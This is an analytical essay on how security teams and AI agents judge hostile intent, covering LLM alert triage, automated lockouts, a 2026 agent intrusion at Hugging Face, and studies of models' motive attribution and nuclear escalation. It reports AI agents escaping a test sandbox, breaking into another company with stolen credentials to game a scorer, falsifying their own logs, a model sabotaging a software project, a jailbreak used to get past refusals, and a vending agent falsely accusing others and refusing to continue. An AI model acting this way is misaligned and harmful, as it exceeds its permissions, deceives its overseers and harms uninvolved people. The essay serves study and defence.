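Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Jajodia and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. Direct-Prompt scored 93% on ALERT-BENCH while missing 40% of the attacks, because most alerts were innocent and it dismissed nearly all of those. A program that dismissed every alert would have scored 82%. On a sample with equal numbers of attacks and innocent alerts, Direct-Prompt would score about 80% at the same error rates, which is the fairer figure to compare with GPT-5's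 98%.

The tasks also differed. Jajodia and colleagues gave the model a file of recorded network traffic for each alert. The model still had to choose tools and examine the file, but it did not have to work out where in a company's logs the evidence might be. The researchers made the 100 alerts from separate recordings of attacks and of innocent traffic, which they cut into pieces of about 10,000 packets (the small units in which networks carry data). Many of the attacks were noisy, such as password guessing or flooding a computer with requests, and probably stand out in a short recording.

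GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4.1, and the choice of model clearly matters. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, got only 75% right on the same 100 alerts and 51% on the other 35. Running GPT-5 on ALERT-BENCH with the simple methods would help show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from having to find the evidence.

GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 innocent alerts, which is encouraging, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. At that rate, with one attack per 1,000 alerts, only about 2.5% of its escalations would be real attacks. GPT-5 also refused some of the study's tasks as violations of its usage policy. The researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, which a security team could hardly rely on during an attack.

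### When the defence locks out its own side

Security software increasingly responds to suspected attacks as well as raising alerts. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents can begin containing a suspected attack almost immediately. The American retailer Target found in 2013 that speed matters. Its new $1.6 million detection system spotted software designed to steal customers' card details and could have deleted it automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security centres are also wary of automatic responses, because they do not trust the alarms enough to let a machine interrupt the business.

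Some automatic responses do so little harm that frequent mistakes are tolerable. At the Illinois centre, 39% of the alerts handled by automatic blocking were benign triggers. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system, and blocking it harmed nobody.

A false alarm is more serious when it locks people out of their accounts. On 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens, the digital passes that keep people signed in, when it should have recorded only information about them. According to SOCRadar, a security company, Microsoft then invalidated the tokens to protect customers, which set off false alerts that the users' credentials had leaked. Microsoft's systems responded by locking the accounts.

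In *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), an administrator describes being locked out. The audit log showed that a Microsoft program called MACE Credential Revocation appeared in the organisation's system at 05:00 UTC on Saturday 19 April and acted on the account within a minute. (SOCRadar dates the lockouts to 20 April, but the log is better evidence for this account.) Many organisations had the same problem that weekend, though Microsoft said it affected only a small percentage of users.

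There were signs that the alerts were wrong. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that some of the accounts had passwords that were not used anywhere else. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, the system also locked out people who signed in without a password, which made an ordinary password leak unlikely. The sudden wave of alerts across unrelated organisations that all used Microsoft also suggested a common cause.

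False lockouts can trigger further alerts. The security company Elastic publishes a rule, *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected*, that flags a burst of lockouts as possible password guessing. According to its instructions, old passwords stored in scripts can cause the same pattern, and analysts should check whether anyone got into an account before it was locked. An automated system that skipped this check could treat another defence's false lockouts as evidence of an attack.

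Locking an account can be reasonable even when an intruder is unlikely, because an intruder left logged in may do far more harm than a single needless lockout. This reasoning assumes that mistakes are independent, but a shared fault can lock out thousands of people at once, including the administrators who would have to restore their access. Limiting how many accounts the software may lock in an hour would contain the damage, provided the software alerts a person as soon as it reaches the limit, since a real attacker may also take over many accounts at once.

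## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. No person had decided to carry out the intrusion, but it was real, unlike in 2025, when Microsoft's systems locked people out of their accounts and there was no intruder. Staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face had to judge what was happening from partial records, and OpenAI's staff misjudged it more than once.

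The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI model has to exploit a specific flaw in a program. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off, to measure their maximum capability. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model accounted for most of the activity. The agents got out of the test environment, collected login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, and used these along with software flaws to enter Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July.

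### Four judgements at OpenAI

The technical report that OpenAI published on the incident describes what its staff saw and decided at each stage.

| Date | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal research network | It came from an evaluation, which need not be stopped |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed the night before, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Repair the service and resume evaluations on 7 July |
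| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Ask, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Unusual activity on internal accounts, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stop the evaluation and contact Hugging Face |

On 27 June the responders correctly traced the scanning to its source. They also found that the agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Their advice was understandable, because a test of hacking is bound to set off security alerts, as the hired testers did at the supercomputing centre in Illinois.

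Tracing the scanning to an evaluation did not show that the scanning was permitted. ExploitGym's instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one target, and the internal network was not that target. The agents had gained administrator access to the service a day before the alert, but staff did not discover this until 5 July.

The outage that led to this discovery was a real malfunction, because the agents had overloaded the service. Responders could have stopped at that explanation, as the engineers at the Saudi petrochemical plant did after its first shutdown, but they looked further and found the compromise. They then took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's maker.

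These repairs addressed how the agents had got in, but not what was driving them to try. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Unlike a repaired part, which does not search for new ways to fail, the agents looked for another way out after the evaluations restarted on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again early on 8 July.

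OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on 17 July shows that it still saw itself as a possible victim. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.) Hugging Face had just announced that autonomous agents had broken in, and OpenAI had known for 12 days that its own agents had taken over an internal service. Together, these facts gave OpenAI good reason to check its own tests, though the connection is much easier to see in hindsight.

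On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, but they had not yet seen any sign of a link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. This was strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion, because the two companies had collected their records separately and the records were very unlikely to match on several details by chance.

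When its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions raises one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A needless pause does far less harm than a missed escape, so even a small chance of an escape justifies pausing.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when the alert came from a network security tool. A responder who had traced it to a known evaluation could have called it a false alarm. To catch such a case, staff would have to show that the activity was authorised as well as where it came from. OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for.

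### What Hugging Face could and could not know

Hugging Face, which uses a language model to triage its security alerts, detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. It then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face, these agents reconstructed the intrusion in hours, when this would usually take days, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company called in outside specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When it published its account on 16 July, it did not know whose the intruding agents were.

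The logs were strong evidence that the access was unauthorised, since the intruder used stolen credentials and copied private data. They also contained signs of deceit, which would be unusual from someone who had entered the wrong system by mistake. One agent described a malicious change to private code as temporary "diagnostics", and another passed off a harmful file as a test.

But nobody could tell from the logs whether a person had intended the break-in. Agents run by a criminal or a spy agency could have left much the same record as a company's runaway test. Hugging Face suggested that the intruder was using either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The main source turned out to be a developer's own unreleased model, a possibility Hugging Face had not mentioned.

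Two clues suggested that the intrusion was a runaway test. The intruder's software appeared to be based on a tool for security research, and much of the data the agents targeted concerned cybersecurity benchmarks. But criminals also use research tools, and a rival company might want the data. Suppose that one such intrusion in 100 is a runaway test, and each clue is three times as likely in a runaway test as in a deliberate attack. If the clues are independent, together they raise the probability of a runaway test from 1% to only about 8%.

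The logs could also have implicated bystanders, because the agents worked partly through accounts belonging to uninvolved people, including a customer of the cloud company Modal. Even the OpenAI server name might have belonged to another victim. OpenAI held the decisive evidence about intent, which was the agents' instructions and written reasoning, and no analysis of Hugging Face's logs could have replaced it.

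### The filters that turned away the responders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face, the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

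The refusal was a hostile-attribution error, the same error GPT-5 had made when researchers asked it to analyse security alerts. A filter that checks only the text of a request is unlikely to avoid this error, because a responder trying to understand a command and an attacker trying to improve it may submit the same text.

There is still a good case for such filters. OpenAI had switched off its own for the ExploitGym tests, and outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Even Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

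Whether a provider should refuse requests containing live attack commands depends on how many come from attackers and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose attackers send 50 of every 1,000 such requests, and helping an attacker does 30 times as much harm as refusing a responder. The provider should then refuse any request with more than a 1/31 chance, or about 3%, of coming from an attacker. Each request has a 5% chance, so the provider should refuse all 1,000, including the 950 from responders.

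Verified access would let the provider treat responders and attackers differently. If 95% of responders and 2% of attackers could pass an identity check, about 900 responders and one attacker would get through. A verified request would then have a 0.1% chance of coming from an attacker, and the provider could safely answer it. About half of those who failed would be attackers, so refusing that group would be much easier to justify.

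In METR's own investigation, researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts and at first ran into the filters too. OpenAI knew who they were and gave them a version without the filters, which they called crucial for their work. A company can't wait days for such access during a break-in, so providers need to verify security teams beforehand. An intruder might still steal a verified account, as the agents stole accounts at Hugging Face, so providers would have to keep monitoring how verified accounts were used.

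A commercial provider prevents less harm by refusing if an attacker can get nearly the same help from an open-weight model like GLM-5.2. If helping an attacker is only ten times as harmful as refusing a responder, the threshold in the example rises to 9%, and the provider should answer everyone. The case for strict filters is therefore strongest for models far more capable than any an attacker could download.

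### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

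The agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They hoped to find the scorer's code, or records of earlier tests, at Hugging Face. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer.

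No such check existed, and according to METR, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face largely because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them.

The agents knew they did not have permission. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. The agents also vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because they considered it social engineering. But these objections rarely stopped them. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

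About 7% of the agents in the transcripts also falsified parts of their own activity records. The examples METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer rather than people. Investigators still cannot treat a record that an agent can alter as independent evidence of what the agent did.

METR's counts are approximate. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They could not rule out that it had misled them, and thought its summaries might be too charitable to the agents. The agents' written reasoning only partly shows why they acted, but it is consistent with what they did, and their statements that they were exceeding their instructions are hard to explain as excuses.

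### Accident or attack?

OpenAI says the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. Willison calls the episode an "accidental attack". According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

The intrusion can fairly be called accidental on OpenAI's part, since there is no evidence that anyone there wanted it, but the word does not fit what the agents did. Unlike a program that deletes the wrong folder because of a typing error, they chose a target, knew they had no permission, disguised some of their actions and persisted for more than two days. If an attack is an act meant to gain unauthorised access, this was one, whether or not the agents have intentions in the full human sense or wished Hugging Face any harm.

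California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed warning signs. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement that the attack was unintended, because harm can be foreseeable without being intended.

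There is a good case that some kind of escape was foreseeable from the warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. The alert of 27 June and the compromise found on 5 July followed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It was harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on a particular company. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of its kind.

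The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is alarming, but it can't be converted to a rate without the number of tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. The reply is a reasonable complaint about fairness but a weak defence against the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because if every laboratory knew of it before July, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

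In the same month, a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running the test. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were off, so it did not have to escape from anything to reach its target.

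The institute tested whether the model attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it frequently said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they think they are not being tested.

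### Defending against conduct that nobody ordered

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When an agent's conduct is hostile and its principal's intentions are unknown, a defender can sort the possible responses by what each one requires the defender to know.

| Response | What the defender needs to establish |
|---|---|
| Cut off access, replace credentials and preserve logs | The access is unauthorised |
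| Warn other victims and the services the intruder passed through | The same intruder has probably used their systems |
| Ask AI developers to check their own agents | The intruder appears to be automated |
| Accuse or retaliate | Who is responsible and what they intended |

Hugging Face had ample evidence to begin responding before it knew whether a person had ordered the intrusion. Waiting to find out would have given the agents more time and would not have changed what Hugging Face had to do. On 13 July it shut the agents out and contacted Modal, which removed their access to the customer's account there. The attack was already fading by then because many of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know. The lockout was therefore only part of the reason the attack ended.

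Locking out an agent may not discourage it, because it may not realise, as a human intruder would, that somebody has noticed it. According to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, one agent mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait until the service recovered. Defenders should therefore expect agents to keep trying, and should keep the barriers in place after the activity stops.

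Finding the principal is more urgent when the intrusion may be unintended, because a company whose test has escaped has good reason to stop its agents when told, unlike a criminal gang. If Hugging Face noticed the OpenAI server name before 20 July, calling OpenAI might have revealed the connection sooner, much as Jim Mimlitz would have explained the Russian login in Illinois if someone had called him. Even if the server's owner had been another victim, the call would have been a useful warning.

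Such a call should ask the developer to stop the agents and preserve their instructions and transcripts. It should not delay the lockout, because a real attacker could also claim that an agent had acted on its own. The transcripts would help test that claim if someone other than the developer could examine them. Until that happens, the defender has no sound basis for retaliation. In this case, retaliation might have hit the Modal customer whose account the agents had taken over.

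## How language-model agents judge hostile intent

AI agents have to judge the intentions of people and other programs, just as people at Hugging Face had to work out what AI agents intended. Agents that triage security alerts already do this. In early 2025, an agent running a simulated vending machine mistook a routine $2 fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

The agent was taking part in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test of how well language models can run a small business for months. The agent starts with $500, orders goods from suppliers by email, sets prices, and directs a second program that fills the vending machine. The simulation charges it $2 a day and ends the run early if it cannot pay for ten days in a row. The suppliers, customers, and email are all simulated.

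### From a late delivery to a federal crime

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reached its accusation in five steps:

1. It assumed that its orders had arrived when they were still on their way. Agents in this test typically took the expected delivery date to mean that the goods were there that morning, although they might come later in the day.
2. The program that fills the machine could not find the goods and reported errors. The agent took this for a system failure and looked for a support team, which did not exist.
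3. It misremembered the rules and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales.
4. It announced that it had closed the business, which had no effect on the simulation.
5. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee. The agent complained of unauthorised charges, then wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

It later listed $24 as stolen and its remaining $476 as "under attack", and refused to go on with the business.

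The simulation would have charged the fee with or without a thief, so the fee was not evidence of theft. Its likelihood ratio was about 1, like that of the Russian login in Illinois once Jim Mimlitz had explained it. But after the agent had accepted that the business was closed, an innocent charge seemed almost impossible, and theft became the best explanation left. The agent could have reached this conclusion without being unusually suspicious. Many people who were certain they had closed an account would call a new charge fraud, though most would first check that the closure had gone through.

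A run with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, went wrong in a similar way. The agent checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, called the replies "deliberately evasive", and shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

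Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times but did not count accusations. If the FBI report was the only accusation in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs, the true share of runs with an accusation could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 70%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made money in three of those runs. Other models made the same mistake about deliveries without blaming anyone. In one run, OpenAI's o3-mini stopped using its tools correctly, and in another, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced despairing messages and quit.

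It is unclear whether newer models still make such accusations. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger test of the same kind, mentions two successors to Vending-Bench, one that lasts a simulated year and one in which several agents compete. But tests of this type mainly measure how much money an agent makes, and an agent could accuse a supplier of fraud and still finish with a profit. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to read the transcripts and count the accusations.

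### How psychologists measure suspicion

A driver with hostile attribution bias who is cut off in traffic will assume the other driver did it on purpose. Psychologists have linked the bias to aggression, paranoia and several psychiatric disorders.

One widely used measure is the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ), which Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007) introduced. They wrote 25 short descriptions of unpleasant events and asked 200 students to rate how intentional each one seemed, from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional). They kept the five rated most intentional, the five rated most accidental and the five closest to the middle. In one scenario, you walk past a group of teenagers at a mall and hear them start to laugh.

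Test-takers imagine each event happening to them. They write why the other person did it, rate intent, anger and blame, and describe how they would respond. Trained raters then score the explanation for hostility and the response for aggression, each from 1 to 5. The averages below come from 322 other students.

| Kind of scenario | Intent ratings used to choose it | Hostility score | Aggression score |
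|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 1.31–2.22 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Ambiguous | 3.89–4.23 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Deliberate | 6.25–6.55 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The accidental scenarios help distinguish people who see malice everywhere from those who see it only when the evidence is unclear. Scoring explanations and responses separately also helps, because someone may suspect malice but not act on it. But the ambiguous scenarios have no right answers, so a high score on them shows that a person is more suspicious than others, not that the suspicions are wrong.

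Language models have been used with this questionnaire only to score people's answers. Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo and Flan-T5 score answers written by people with and without brain injuries. The models' scores agreed well with those of trained raters. The study did not test the models' own bias, and a model that recognises a hostile interpretation in someone else's answer may or may not make such interpretations itself.

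### Models that see less malice than people do

The most direct test so far suggests that models are not overly suspicious. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Models rated how far the doctor acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm. Wu and Shi compared the models' ratings with those of 867 people from earlier research.

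When a doctor reported fraud, all ten models rated the doctor's wish to harm lower than people did. The ratings from four recent Claude models were between 0.08 and 1.71 points lower on a six-point scale. Like people, the models gave their highest ratings when the doctor went to the press.

The gap was wider when models answered in their own words. Given a similar story about an insurance company, between 8% and 16% of people suggested that the whistleblower wanted to hurt or embarrass colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, did so in at most 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair had little effect. People never saw the version with the grudge, so it is unclear whether the model overreacted to it.

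Training might keep a model from reporting malice that it represents internally. To check for this, Wu and Shi used a linear probe, a simple formula that uses a network's internal activity to estimate how strongly it represents something, such as a motive. They put the probe's readings and Gemma's ratings on a common scale, where 1 matched texts that openly stated a wish to harm and 0 matched texts that stated the opposite motive. When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, the internal reading was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02, a difference within the margin of error. When the story stated that the doctor wanted to harm the colleague, the internal reading rose to about 0.9 or higher, which shows that the probe could detect malice.

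Gemma therefore does not seem to have represented more suspicion internally than it reported. It did overstate virtue, rating duty at 1.18 when the internal reading was 0.69. The probe can miss information that the network stores in another form, and Wu and Shi could examine the internals of only this one model.

The story never reveals the doctor's real motive, so models may not be wrong to see less malice than people do. Most readers also sympathise with a whistleblower, whereas a defensive system has to judge strangers and unexplained events. A model that sees less malice would wrongly infer hostile intent less often but miss more attacks. That would fit language models' dismissal of many attacks in alert triage, though searches that returned nothing explain at least some of those dismissals.

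The jump after the grudge sentence also matters for defensive systems, because an alert headed "suspected intrusion" gives an agent a reason to see malice before it examines any evidence. The vending agent gave itself such a reason when it decided that the business was closed. A model could therefore assume innocent causes in short tests and still make wild accusations after weeks of accumulated mistakes.

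### Other tests of motive and blame

Recognising a motive is a separate ability from acting on it. An earlier paper from the same group, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), found that people who thought the whistleblower wanted to do harm rated the whistleblower's character lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. A model may therefore reach the same verdict as a person while giving hardly any weight to malice.

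Another test suggests that some models have trouble with unintended harm. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged responsibility correctly in 62.8% of cases where the person acted intentionally, but in only 42.0% of cases where they did not. This gap is worrying for a system that will mostly encounter accidents. These figures alone do not show whether the model blamed people too much or too little.

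Models also need to account for what a source has to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested this with controlled experiments from cognitive science in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (NeurIPS 2025). The models gave less weight to claims from biased sources, much as people do. They did less well with real sponsored adverts, partly because other details distracted them. Drawing their attention to the source's intentions and incentives brought them much closer to the rational answer.

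This is encouraging, since a defender could easily add such an instruction. But an advertiser wants to sell something, not to cause harm, and everybody knows that adverts have a motive. An agent examining a failed sensor does not know whether anyone with a motive was involved.

### What crisis simulations show

Researchers have tested models much more often on what they would do in an international crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, is the largest of the tests described here. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

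In 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of responses. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

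All five answers were identical on only 43% of the escalation questions. A model that picked its favourite answer 85% of the time would give five identical answers about 44% of the time, so this result doesn't mean that the models were choosing at random. More seriously, on 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be very different.

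In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

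The rules encouraged this because the side that escalated further usually gained territory. Deadlines also encouraged it. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline.

Simple changes can make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. They changed its instructions and its temperature, which controls how random its output is, and ran each version ten times.

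| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are weak support for that conclusion. Their wargame began in peacetime, so it could not show whether the same instructions would make a model too slow to respond to a real attack. The summary of research was the only change that mentioned misunderstandings, and it covered the risk that opponents would misread the model's actions, not the risk that the model would misread theirs.

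### Misreading intent or preferring force

None of these escalation scores measures how well a model judges intent. A model may escalate because it wrongly believes that an attack is under way, or because it prefers force even when its beliefs are accurate. (A model's "beliefs" are the estimates that guide its choices, and its "preferences" are how it weighs outcomes.) *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why these two causes are especially hard to tell apart in language models. An observer who sees a dog run towards unattended food can guess what it believes, because the observer can safely assume that the dog wants to eat. Nobody can be as confident about what a language model wants, if anything, so its action leaves both its beliefs and its goals uncertain.

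Jensen and colleagues' benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot identify a misreading, and it offers no option to ask for more information. The difference in results between North Korea and the United States might reflect prejudice, or a reasonable view of how the two countries' nuclear policies differ.

Payne's simulation comes closer to measuring how models judge intent, because it recorded each model's prediction of its opponent's action separately from the model's own action. Its escalation scale, hidden from the models, ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' actions by 43 points, while Gemini overestimated them by 55 and Claude by only 6. Claude still reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, more often than either of the other models, and its small overestimate is unlikely to explain that.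 In its explanations, Claude often mentioned looking strong and seizing an opportunity.

A frightened opponent and an aggressive one may make the same move, so a model can predict an action correctly and still misjudge the intent behind it. In their written assessments, the models misjudged intent in both directions. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to "poor self-calibration", although Claude was doing it on purpose. In another assessment, a model considered whether an opponent's mismatched signals came from deception or poor impulse control, and concluded that "we should assume the former".

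Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more drastic one. Only the model that had made the choice learned that this was an accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and two of those were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step. The game is a limited test of whether models can tell an accident from an attack, because the opposing model had almost no evidence to go on. A model could disclose an accident in a public statement, but models often made misleading statements. In one of the seven scenarios, the instructions also told the model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, which settled the question of intent in advance.

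### Evidence that would separate the two

Three hypothetical models all launch a strike after the same ambiguous explosion, when the true probability of an attack is 20%. Model A overestimates the probability at 80%. Model B estimates it correctly but treats ignoring an attack as nine times as bad as striking needlessly, so its threshold for acting is 10%. Model C also estimates it correctly but would strike anyway to gain territory. Their actions look the same until someone changes the information they are given.

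| Model | Why it strikes | When told that the probability is 20% | When told that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misreads the evidence | Holds back | Holds back |
| B | Fears missing an attack | Strikes | Holds back |
| C | Wants what force can gain | Strikes | Strikes |

Training in probability would help model A but not B or C, which already estimate the risk correctly. Clear evidence of an accident would stop A and B from striking, but not C. An instruction to think about de-escalation might stop all three, so a lower escalation score does not show that a model has become better at recognising accidents.

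The comparison works only if the models believe what they are told. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, telling Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce its attacks. Either a mistaken belief about the target did not cause the attacks, or the model did not believe the correction. Asking a model for its estimate before and after the correction would help show which. A probe like Wu and Shi's could check whether the model's internal activity had changed as well as its answer.

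Researchers could do the same with the vending agent by replaying its run from just before the first complaint and adding a sentence explaining that the $2 fee continues until the simulation ends. If the agent then did not complain, its false belief about the closure probably caused the accusation. If it accepted the explanation and still wrote to the FBI, correcting its facts would not be enough to prevent the accusation.

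## Training and testing calibrated judgements of intent

A defensive system that overestimates the probability of attack may strike after an accident, even if its designers have sensibly weighed the harm each mistake would do. Developers can train a system to give better probabilities by scoring them against what investigators later find. They have to choose the scoring rule carefully, because some rules reward guessing or exaggeration.

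### Scores that reward honesty

Let q be the probability of attack that a system states for an anomaly. Two scores are in common use, and for both of them lower is better:

- **Brier score:** (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an attack and 0 for anything else.
- **Logarithmic score:** −ln(q) if there was an attack, and −ln(1 − q) if there was not.

Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of attack. A system that outputs 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 if there was an attack and 0.09 if there was not. Its expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, and any other probability would give a higher, and therefore worse, expected score.

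| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 1.64 |

This holds for any true probability p, because the expected Brier score equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The system cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

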